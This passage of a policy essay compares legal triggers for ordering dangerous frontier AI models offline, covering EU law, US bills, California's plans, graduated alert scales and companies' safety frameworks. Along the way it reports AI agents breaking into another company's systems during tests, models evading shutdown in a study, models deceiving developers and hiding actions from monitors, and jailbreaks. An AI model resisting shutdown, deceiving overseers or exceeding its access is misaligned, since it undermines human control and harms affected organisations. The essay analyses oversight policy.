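At this stage the burden of proof moves to the Commission, which would have to justify its request before the EU's courts. The Act is oddly vague about how much the Commission must show. It requires a "serious and substantiated concern" for requests to reduce a risk, but for the more drastic step of withdrawing a model, it requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate". A court might apply the higher standard to both. *Pfizer* would be a natural guide. Under it, a repeated test of Heron could be enough evidence, but the Commission would have to explain any decision to override its own scientists.

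These powers are not designed for a crisis that develops in a day. The Commission normally gives the developer at least ten working days to respond before it acts, although it can waive this period in urgent cases. The Act sets no end date for restrictions. It also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Commission might have had no authority over tests like those that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

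### Can a developer prove a negative?

Developers object that they cannot prove a model will never help cause a disaster, since tests cover only the methods that someone has tried. A law requiring such proof would in effect ban every frontier model. The Fifth Circuit made a similar point in a 1991 asbestos case, observing that banning almost any product would make the world safer. A heavy burden of proof would also favour the largest companies, which can afford the testing and the lawyers.

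The objection is sound against a demand for zero risk, which none of these systems makes. A law can instead require a stated level of confidence about a stated risk. By a standard statistical rule, if something does not happen in *n* independent trials, one can be about 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/*n*. If Heron's safeguards held in 3,000 independent attempts to make it attack a waterworks, the developer could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand such attempts would succeed. That result would not cover kinds of attempt the developer had never tried, so an outside team should choose some of the attempts.

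Those who want to put the burden on developers reply that developers hold the evidence. Only the company has the unreleased model, the training records and the logs of what customers ask for. No regulator could have searched Anthropic's transcripts for break-ins without the company's help. If the government must prove danger using only what a company chooses to disclose, the company gains by testing less and disclosing less. The Toxic Substances Control Act had this defect for 40 years, because EPA needed evidence of a possible risk before it could require the tests that would have revealed the risk.

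This reply shows that the developer should produce the evidence, but not that it should lose whenever the evidence is inconclusive. A law can separate the two, as REACH does. It could require Heron's developer to hand over its results and give an independent team access to the model. If the developer refused, officials could treat the refusal as a reason to keep the model off the market. If it cooperated and the results were still ambiguous, officials would have to show a significant risk themselves to extend a 30-day order.

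Officials also need a deadline, or a developer that has done everything asked of it could be stuck in a queue like the EPA's. There are far fewer frontier models than new chemicals, so a well-staffed testing body should be able to keep up. If the testing body missed its deadline for a model kept on the company's own servers, the company could go ahead and sell access, because officials could still have the model switched off later. For a first release of dangerous weights, it would be safer to make the developer wait a little longer, with a judge approving each extension.

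## What triggers do current AI laws and bills use?

Congress has not yet passed a law that lets an official stop a dangerous frontier model, with or without a judge's approval. Between July and November 2026, members of both parties in the House, one AI company and a panel advising California's governor each proposed a way to stop one. Some of these proposals would let officials act on a forecast of harm, while others would require something to have gone wrong first, even if nobody was hurt.

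### What companies must already report

California, New York and Illinois have laws aimed at frontier developers. California's *SB 53*, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must report when theft of a model's weights, tampering with the weights, or loss of control of a model causes death or injury, and when a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. They must also report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

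Only the last of these can happen without harm. Heron's developer would not have had to report the March test, the May leak of the weights or the June intrusion as incidents, because nobody was hurt until July. Large developers must also send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, so officials might have learned about the waterworks test confidentially through those assessments.

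Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours, according to the text on CounselStack. California's attorney general can seek civil penalties from violators, but the law gives nobody the power to stop a model. It is weaker in this respect than the EU's AI Act, which lets the Commission ask for a model's withdrawal. A staff analysis for the California State Assembly noted that a July 2025 version of SB 53 treated shutdown only as something for developers to disclose. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

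New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and shortens the usual deadline for reporting safety incidents to 72 hours. The version legislators first passed also barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law left out this ban, which would have been a true capability trigger. Even these modest laws may not last, since DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that a federal draft published in June could override three state laws on frontier developers.

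### An order after an incident

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a model after determining that a "covered incident has occurred". Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Their announcement, Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a power over any AI system "that can cause catastrophic harm", which sounds like a capability trigger even though the bill requires an incident.

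One kind of covered incident is conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. The others, which require no harm, are interference with a lawful instruction to shut the model down, a model's concealment of an ability, intention or action from the systems that monitor it, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Because a near miss would often be enough, the bill sits closer to the middle of the range than its wording first suggests. A model that hid one action from its monitors for a few hours could qualify, although the Secretary's response would have to be proportionate.

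Under the bill, nothing that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing" can support an order. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful* mentions a Berkeley study in which seven frontier models worked to avoid being shut down. That finding could not support an order until a model did the same thing in ordinary use. The exclusion makes sense because companies would test less if a bad result could close them down. But OpenAI's agents were also taking part in a test when they attacked Hugging Face. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face reported the break-in, which may be why it doesn't deal clearly with tests that affect outside systems. A judge could reasonably decide that an attack on another company is no longer testing, since the bill defines red-teaming as done "in a controlled environment", though it leaves "other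 structured testing" undefined.

The bill also covers models that disobey much better than it covers models that obey criminals. In July, an intruder used a copy of Heron to poison a town, and the model followed his instructions. Whether this was a covered incident depends on the words "unintended by a developer or operator". The developer did not intend the attack, but the intruder did, and someone who runs his own copy of a model is arguably its operator. On that reading, the attack was not a covered incident, regardless of how many people fell ill.

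The bill is clearer about procedure. The Secretary would consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order. The company would have to keep the model's weights and records and warn its users. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The request would fail if the Secretary didn't respond for five days. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. Judging by Anthropic's Pentagon case, a model might be offline for a month before that court ruled even on an emergency request. The bill sets no end date for an order.

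A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. Other violations, such as failing to maintain the ability to switch a model off, could bring penalties of up to $2 million a day. The bill covers only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. At $20 million a day, a company earning $500 million a year from those models would owe that amount in 25 days.

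Under the bill, when the department writes its standing rules, it must consider requiring companies to be able to slow or restrict a model if there is "evidence of a credible risk" of an incident. But the power to issue an emergency order begins only after an incident. Lieu said on CNBC in August that unauthorised hacks by AI models made it urgent to pass the bill this year (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)). If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

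Representative Jay Obernolte introduced another bill, the *Frontier Act*, in the U.S. House of Representatives in July to create federal oversight of frontier AI. According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a November update would add civil penalties for near misses and require companies to report more kinds of incident, including deception by models. Fines might make companies more careful, but they could also discourage them from searching for their own near misses the way Anthropic did when it went through its old transcripts.

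### An order based on a forecast

In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had given lawmakers a draft bill. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), which relays the report, the bill would let the government seek to block a model that posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a model creating or releasing a biological weapon, escaping its developer's control or carrying out a cyberattack. California's SB 53 already uses the same numbers and a similar list of causes to define a catastrophic risk.

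The numbers in the draft describe the size of the predicted disaster, and nobody has to be hurt first. Critics who accused Anthropic of letting technology companies set an acceptable body count misread this. They are right to worry about smaller attacks, since a forecast of 40 deaths would fall short of the threshold unless the damage was also enormous. A bigger weakness is that the reported threshold covers only how bad the harm would be. By the break-even formula, the case for an order depends just as much on how likely the harm is, and "foreseeable" could describe a chance of 1% or 60%.

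Under the draft, outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the department. The department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model's release or use. If an evaluator finished assessing Osprey on a Tuesday, the department might not hear about a risk until Friday, the day Osprey's developer planned to publish the weights. The deadline should be a few hours when a release is that close.

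No other federal agency could suspend a model under this scheme. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a rule after its disputes with the Commerce Department and the Pentagon. But requiring a judge's approval beforehand would also protect companies that are less able to defend themselves. That requirement would have made officials present their evidence about Fable 5 before the shutdown.

On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The Act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and create an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). This is another forecast trigger, because a danger can exist before anyone is injured, but "immediate" sounds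 stricter than "imminent". A court might accept that Osprey was an immediate danger just before publication, but probably not that Heron was one in March, when the model was still on its developer's servers.

Senators were also negotiating a broader bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The trigger for blocking a model would depend largely on how the senators defined "unsafe".

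The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is the bill closest to a capability trigger. It would create a federal programme to test advanced models before deployment, with the stated purpose of giving Congress data on which to base regulation. The programme could supply the evidence for an emergency order, but the bill does not define what result would justify one.

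### California's plan and Britain's refusal

*Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that in September 2026, two years after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules and revived the bill's idea of a kill switch. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) cites AI agents that had defeated companies' security and apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI. It also notes that 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in California, so a state order could reach many of the most important developers.

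The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists a power to order an immediate shutdown "in an emergency". It also proposes letting the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Such a cap would restrict a capability before any incident.

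The shutdown power would be a last resort for when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Refusal is easier to prove than danger, and requiring it protects companies that cooperate. The power would have made little difference at OpenAI in July, since the company stopped the tests itself once it understood what its agents were doing.

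The panel also wants companies to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, which would help officials respond during an attack. The shorter deadline would not have helped with the false tip to the Philadelphia police, because Anthropic overlooked it for more than two months. The panel's proposal to widen the kinds of incident companies must report may matter more, given how much SB 53 now leaves out. State legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority".

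Britain is not planning anything similar. In June an MP complained that the country had no big red button, and in September the government rejected calls for an AI kill switch. The headline of Hale's (2026) report, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, sums up the main objection, that Britain would remain at the mercy of systems built in the United States. This is a fair point about a model that escapes from an American laboratory, but a poor reason for the government to have no power over data centres in Britain or over a British company about to publish dangerous weights.

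### Heron under each trigger

The table runs from forecasts of harm to events that have already happened.

| Measure | Trigger | Evidence required | Who decides | Role of the courts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a listed cause | An outside evaluator's finding | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Approval before any order | Draft shown to lawmakers |
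| SAFE AI Act | A serious and immediate danger | A judgement about the danger, with no published measure | A federal authority | For the bill's text to settle, though the sponsors promise due process | Outline |
| California's report | An emergency in which a company refuses to contain its system | A judgement about the emergency, and the refusal | State officials | For legislators to settle | Recommendation |
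| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident outside testing | The Secretary's determination, with no stated standard of proof | Secretary of Homeland Security | Review afterwards by the D.C. Circuit | House bill |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | The developer's own discovery | Nobody can stop the model; the developer must report | Civil penalties for breaking the law | In force |

Heron's March test on the replica waterworks and the June intrusion with a leaked copy, which an operator caught in time, show how much the choice of trigger matters.

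| Measure | March test | June near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Possibly, if a judge thinks the April launch makes an attack imminent | Probably, because somebody has now tried |
| SAFE AI Act | Probably not, since the danger is not yet immediate | Probably |
| California's report | No, if the company cooperates | No, if the company cooperates |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No, because it happened in a test | Probably not, because the model obeyed the intruder and did little damage |
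| SB 53 | No report of an incident | No report, because nobody was hurt |

None of the five triggers clearly applies to the March test. Only the two forecast triggers probably apply in June, and by then an order to the company would no longer affect the leaked copies. The result for June would be different if the near miss involved a model acting on its own. If a customer had asked Heron, running on the company's servers, to check the waterworks' software for errors, and Heron had changed the dosing without being asked, that would be a loss of control under Lieu and Moran's bill, and the Secretary could order a shutdown the same day.

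These measures also treat the release of weights differently. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge could suspend a model's "release or use", which would cover Osprey's publication on Friday if the risk counted as imminent. The draft is less certain to cover a model that helps a person make a biological weapon, as Osprey does, because the reported wording concerns a model that creates or releases one. The AI Kill Switch Act would do almost nothing about Osprey, because its orders stop a company from running a model or giving people access to it, and no covered incident would have occurred.

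### Are the triggers clear enough?

Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers want kill switches but leave it "dangerously unclear" who activates them, what they shut off and when their use is justified. They wrote in October, before the California report and the SAFE AI Act outline, both of which strengthen their criticism. Bureau of AI likewise points out that California's "emergency" and the outline's "serious and immediate danger" require judgement and cannot be measured. If several proposals passed, a company might also face orders from both Washington and Sacramento about the same model.

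The criticism is less fair to the AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu said that the government needs "the clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models, and his bill names an official, lists the actions that official can order and defines the incidents it covers. Moran called for "achievable policy", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill's definitions are fairly precise, but they miss some of the most dangerous cases, such as an obedient model used by a terrorist, and cover minor misbehaviour by an AI agent.

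The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act answer that their work is unfinished. Beyer said they had released the outline to attract criticism and were still taking advice on the text. Jacobs said the law should be able to adapt as the technology changes, which is a reasonable argument against writing a test score into a statute. But flexible wording favours officials in court, because judges usually defer more when Congress has left a judgement to the executive. A company challenging an order would have little basis for arguing that officials had misapplied the word "serious".

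Industrial safety offers a model for a better trigger. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes the emergency systems at refineries and chemical plants, which halt a process when they identify hazardous conditions. A pressure valve, for example, opens before an explosion happens. Engineers can set its limit because they have an agreed way to measure pressure, but no measure for AI is as dependable. Lawmakers could still keep a flexible standard and require officials to make specific findings on the questions a court would ask about an order against Osprey. Officials could then update the tests without a new law from Congress, and a judge could check the findings.

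Critics also doubt that a shutdown would work or be safe. A Washington Examiner opinion piece, *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), argues that it would be unsafe. The AI Kill Switch Act partly addresses this risk by requiring the department to consider whether slowing or stopping a model could disrupt critical infrastructure. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that American authorities could not quickly and legally stop an escaped system by cutting its electricity. Officials might not know which building the system was running in. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost grid power. Colgan and colleagues think the courts are the realistic route if a company will not act voluntarily.

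This is a particular problem for California's proposal, because the state would issue its order only after a company had refused to act, when the company would be least likely to obey. A daily fine like the one in Lieu and Moran's bill would pressure a defiant company, but it wouldn't help if a model had locked out its operators.

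## Would graduated alert levels work better than a single declaration?

Most of the shutdown powers in these proposals have a single threshold. Once it is met, officials can order a model offline, but until then they can do little more than ask questions. Heron's March test falls short of nearly all the thresholds, although it would justify many less disruptive steps, such as repeating the test and warning the waterworks. A graduated system would let officials take those steps at lower alert levels. In line with the break-even formula, weak evidence would permit only measures that cause little disruption and are easy to undo, and officials would need stronger evidence, or actual harm, to go further.

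Governments have already tried such scales for terrorism, cyberattacks and disease, with mixed results.

### Five colours for terrorism

In March 2002 the US government introduced a colour scale for the threat of terrorism, running from green (low) through blue, yellow and orange to red (severe). The national level started at yellow and never fell below it. The level for air travel rose in August 2006, after British police broke up a plot to blow up transatlantic flights, and was still orange when the government abolished the scale in 2011. Officials had little incentive to lower it, because they would be blamed if an attack followed, whereas leaving it alone didn't put their jobs at risk.

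The colours also gave people little information. An orange alert rarely specified a place or a kind of attack, so a family in Nebraska got much the same warning as a bank in Manhattan. Cities still paid for extra police, which the US Conference of Mayors estimated cost about $70 million a week in early 2003. Tom Ridge, the first homeland security secretary, later wrote that cabinet colleagues had pressed him to raise the level just before the 2004 presidential election, and that he had wondered whether their motive was political.

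The scale that replaced it in April 2011 had two levels, "elevated" for a credible threat and "imminent" for one that was also specific and close. Each alert had to describe the threat, suggest what people could do, and include an expiry date, so no official had to risk lowering it. But officials then issued no alerts for more than four years. In December 2015 the department added a "bulletin" for general trends, and it has since issued a long series of them, often replacing one as it expired, which comes close to the old scale's permanent yellow.

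### Cyber incidents and pandemics

The US scale for cyber incidents, introduced in 2016, has caused less trouble, probably because it is meant for officials rather than the public. It rates incidents from 0 to 5 by how likely they are to affect matters such as public safety, national security and the economy, and how badly. At level 3 or above, agencies set up a joint group to coordinate their response. They did so in December 2020, after Russian hackers had tampered with SolarWinds software, and stood the group down the following April. An incident can reach level 5 before it does any damage if it poses an imminent threat to people's lives. But the scale only covers incidents, so it would not apply to Heron's March test. A high rating also gives officials no new power over the company whose product is involved.

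Until September 2025, the World Health Organization had only one formal alert level, the "public health emergency of international concern". Its expert committee was divided over the new coronavirus on 22 and 23 January 2020, and the organisation declared an emergency on 30 January. Many governments did little until 11 March, when its director-general called the outbreak a pandemic, a word that had no legal effect under the organisation's rules. In June 2024 member states added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", which took effect in September 2025, although the United States rejected the change. It applies to a contagious disease that already counts as an international emergency. The disease must also be spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and causing serious disruption, or be at high risk of doing so, which means that even the highest alert can be declared before the worst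 harm happens.

The new tier may prevent another month like February 2020, but it could also lead governments to wait for the higher alert and ignore the lower one. An AI scale would have the same weakness unless its lower levels came with their own duties.

### Which AI incidents should move a government up a level?

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, published by the research organisation RAND in July 2025, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when an AI system escaping human control should trigger an emergency response. Experts disagreed on which abilities could lead to a loss of control and what the best warning signs were, and companies had not settled on a consistent way to escalate.

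A framework from April 2026 offers a more systematic answer. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, set out eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. Officials first ask whether AI helped cause the incident and whether the rules exclude it, as they might exclude a military operation. They then look for three events that justify escalation even if nobody has been hurt: a model helps someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, its weights are stolen, or its developer loses control of it. If none of these has happened, officials ask

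- whether the incident shares a cause with earlier ones, in which case they judge them together
- what kind of harm it did, and how severe the harm was on a five-level scale
- whether containing it requires help from other countries
- whether it did permanent damage that affects other countries
- whether it was a near miss that exposed a weakness others share.

The answers lead to one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

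The three exceptions to the rule of waiting for harm copy the older public health practice of requiring countries to report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues defend them on the grounds that there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and the damage. A developer may know that someone has stolen its weights but never learn what the thief does with them. Under these exceptions, Heron's case would have escalated in May, two months before anyone fell ill. The comparison with smallpox is less convincing for help with weapons, because a chatbot's help can range from a textbook definition to the missing step in making one.

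The researchers tried their criteria on ten incidents and classified five as escalate, two as alert and three as discard. One alert concerned Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where security researchers took under three minutes to get into an exposed database holding about 1.5 million access tokens. Little harm followed, but the incident met the near-miss criterion because criminals could have done a great deal of harm with the same access. The criteria worked less well on an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, which the researchers discarded because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Officials often don't yet know the cause during an emergency, as at Hugging Face in July, so an unconfirmed role for AI might deserve an alert while investigators look into it. Ten incidents is also a small sample, and the researchers accept that other assessors might have judged some of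 them differently.

In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), Alejandro Ortega of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research proposes a simpler test for what should count as an incident. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to write a "national security case" arguing from evidence that the model poses no unacceptable threat. Any later event that weakens a claim in that document would be an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours to report it. Heron's developer might have claimed that its safeguards would stop an amateur from attacking infrastructure. The April jailbreak would have weakened that claim, so the company would have had to report it within 24 hours, without first deciding how dangerous it was.

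Nuclear regulation works in a similar way. In 2024 an American power plant reported that a backup containment structure had been out of service for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor was about to melt down. Ortega concedes that developers would have a reason to claim as little as possible, and suggests that the government review each case before release. He leaves open how much an event must weaken a claim to count, and what to do about open-weight models. His proposal also covers only publicly released models, so the government would have to extend it to models used inside a company to cover tests like those that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The proposal would suit the bottom of an alert scale well, because reporting takes little effort. A weakened claim would be a poor reason to shut a model down, since the event may have weakened it only slightly.

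### The scales companies already use

Several AI companies have had capability-based scales for years. The scales are built from "if-then commitments", a term from the policy analyst Holden Karnofsky, which require certain protections to be in place if a model has a certain ability. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that these commitments let people prepare together even if they disagree about how soon the danger will arrive.

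OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of capability. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with "Critical" capability could open new ones. The company requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it also requires them during development. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

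OpenAI put this to use in August 2026 with an unreleased model called Astra. After several days of tests, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, though it had not shown that it had. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI still tightened security around the model, began monitoring all its work as an agent, and paused the internal activities that did not yet meet the new requirements. This is a good example of a graduated response because OpenAI acted on uncertain evidence with measures that it could reverse and that let most of the work continue. But it did not say what result would let it relax them.

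Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further protection. Under the September 2025 version of its framework, the company runs tests meant to give early warning before a model reaches one of these levels. Once a model reaches a level, the company reviews a written safety argument before releasing the model.

Anthropic has moved away from fixed levels. In its original policy, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes, it promised to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level. It dropped that promise in February 2026. The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead lists four thresholds: help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, misaligned models in positions of trust, and the automation of research.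 For each threshold, the company separately lists what it plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not promise to follow the industry recommendations alone, because if a careful company paused by itself, less careful ones might set the pace. It would delay a highly capable model if it had a clear lead, or if its rivals had strong protections and it did not.

METR's policy director warned that giving up all-or-nothing thresholds could have a "frog-boiling effect", in which danger rises gradually and no single step seems bad enough to stop for. Anthropic counters that detailed lists of controls, written in advance, turned out to be too rigid. Its record partly supports both views. It revised its threshold for automated research in April and again in July, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A threshold would not constrain a company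 much if the company could redefine it as its models got closer. A government scale should therefore let testers update the tests, but the company being tested should not decide which level applies.

Anthropic can still act without a binding rule. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that in August the company raised its rating for one group of risks, such as models tampering with an organisation's systems, from "very low" to "low" after its models' break-ins. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that on 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, though a rival remains free to keep releasing its own.

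### Capability thresholds in China's emergency system

China already has a national system that could include such thresholds. Its emergency law divides emergency management into prevention, early warning, response and recovery, and its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Official guidance from September 2025 sorts AI security incidents into four levels of severity. The levels apply to events, so a dangerous test result does not raise the level.

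Zhang and colleagues propose adding capability thresholds to the prevention and early-warning phases. Developers must already assess a model for 31 risks, mostly related to its content, before offering it to the public. The proposal would also require them to test for catastrophic abilities and keep a written policy listing several thresholds above the model's current level, with the protections needed at each. A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory has a similar structure, with "yellow lines" that call for extra precautions and "red lines" that can stop a release.

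The proposal is practical because it extends a check that regulators already carry out, but it relies heavily on companies to test themselves. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, three Chinese companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and none had done so when Zhang and colleagues wrote.

### A worked scale

The scale below combines capability evidence with incidents. The time limits are only illustrations.

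| Level | Evidence | Measures | Time limit | Way down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No unresolved warning | Routine tests and incident reports | None | Not needed |
| Check | One alarming test, or an event that weakens a developer's safety claim | The developer hands over its results and gives government testers access. They try the same test on rival models | 14 days | A second team cannot repeat the result, or many models can already do the same |
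| Prepare | A second team confirms a dangerous ability | Officials help likely targets repair weaknesses. The developer secures the weights and gives two weeks' notice of any release | 60 days, renewable only on new evidence | The targets are secure, or the safeguards hold up against outside testers |
| Restrict | A confirmed ability plus failed safeguards, a near miss, or an approaching release of the weights. Theft of the weights or loss of control is enough alone | An emergency order covering one model, which suspends public access, delays release or stops cloud companies from hosting leaked copies. Vetted defenders and testers keep access | 30 days, with a judge's approval for any extension | A fix passes outside tests, or an equal model is free to download |
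| Emergency | A serious incident that could happen again, or specific intelligence that someone is preparing one | Orders covering several models or companies, and an emergency declaration if ordinary powers are inadequate | 30 days unless Congress approves more | The attacks stop and the main targets are secure. The model then moves to Prepare |

Heron would have entered Check in March and moved to Prepare once a second team had repeated the waterworks test. The engineers would have started repairs before the launch. In April the jailbreak would have justified an order to suspend public access, and in May the leak would have let officials turn to the cloud companies. Only the poisoning in July would have raised the level to Emergency. Osprey would have stayed at Prepare as long as its developer kept it on its own servers, and the plan to publish on Friday would have moved it to Restrict.

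The scale would have changed the response to Fable 5 a good deal. Amazon's finding was a single result, so it would have triggered the Check level. Officials could have demanded the full report and had their own testers try the technique on rival models, as Anthropic did later. If the results had been alarming, officials could have ordered Fable 5 suspended without taking Mythos 5 from its vetted users. The drawback is that anyone could have used the jailbreak for a few more days.

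Like the cyber scale, though, this one would give officials no new powers by itself, so the Restrict level would have little effect until Congress passed a law that let someone issue the order.

### Levels that never fall

Each level on this scale expires by default. Officials can get round an expiry date by reissuing the same warning, as the terrorism bulletins show, so Prepare can continue only on new evidence. The levels also apply to one model at a time. New frontier models will usually be more capable than the last, so a single national level for AI would probably rise to Prepare and stay there, and people would stop noticing it.

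Some harms have no clear beginning or end, which makes this problem harder. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Treating that harm as a trigger would keep the alert on permanently, but excluding it would mean ignoring a serious problem. The researchers suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. An unusual change in the harm, rather than its existence, would then trigger an alert. Developers would first have to agree on how to count such cases, and hardly any of the data is public.

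### Vague middle levels

Orange failed partly because nobody knew what it required. "Prepare" could fail too if officials used it to show concern without doing anything. Attaching duties to it would help, as would a test that people can apply under pressure. The EU's rules on digital failures in finance are a useful model because they use measures such as whether an incident affects more than 10% of users or lasts longer than 24 hours. By contrast, the EU's AI Act counts some breaches of fundamental rights as serious incidents, and an engineer on a night shift would struggle to recognise such a breach.

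Precise numerical thresholds also have a drawback, because an event just below the threshold gets no response. The scale above mostly avoids numbers and relies on evidence an outsider can verify, such as a second team's result. Officials would still have to judge whether safeguards had "failed" if they stopped 99 attacks out of 100.

### Delay while climbing

Graduated levels could delay action if officials treated each one as a compulsory stage. If they had spent the full 14 days at Check and the full 60 at Prepare, Heron would not have reached Restrict until mid-May, about six weeks after it went on sale and possibly after its weights had leaked. The time limits therefore have to be maximums, and officials must be free to go straight to whatever level the evidence supports. If a model's weights are stolen, officials should move it to Restrict within hours, even from Normal.

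Making powers start automatically would also save time. Chatham House, a London think tank, recommended in March 2026 that governments prepare contingency powers that pre-defined triggers would activate, subject to scrutiny and limits set by judges. Automatic activation makes sense for Check, where a mistake does little harm. It would be risky for Restrict, because even a fairly good test can produce mostly false alarms. At that level, the trigger should instead allow an official to act, and the official should have to sign the order and give reasons.

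### Preparing responses instead of predicting threats

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (August 2026), Mengesha, Collins and colleagues question whether governments should put so much effort into thresholds. They argue that AI is too hard to predict, and that disputes over where a threshold lies, or whether a model has crossed it, can block action. They point to Britain, which ranked pandemic influenza as its top risk from 2008 to 2020 and then faced a virus that people without symptoms could spread. They would have governments start by identifying and building the abilities they would need in many different crises, such as shutting down a model or tracing an attack.

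The team listed 65 government abilities and planned to rate each against 28 scenarios, covering loss of control, seizures of power, biological weapons and cyberattacks. For each pair, raters ask whether the ability would help, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. In a pilot, the team rated 13 abilities and judged that a government could seldom improvise 12 of them when it needed them. Some loss-of-control scenarios required up to 12 abilities at once, so lacking one could cause the whole response to fail. Coordination between agencies and countries ranked near the top under most of the strategies a government might choose, which suggests that officials could start there without first agreeing on how likely a disaster is.

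The ratings are weak evidence. At most two members of the research team rated each ability, and Mengesha and colleagues treat the numbers as illustrations. The basic argument is still persuasive, and the 2026 cases fit it. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September although the alert had worked.

But preparation cannot replace a scale, because someone still has to decide when to use what the government has prepared. The researchers acknowledge that their method does not specify triggers, but it does help decide what to do first. Before Congress debates the exact wording of Restrict, the government could name the agency that would issue the order, find out whom to call at each cloud company at night, and hold a drill to see how long it takes to get a model offline.
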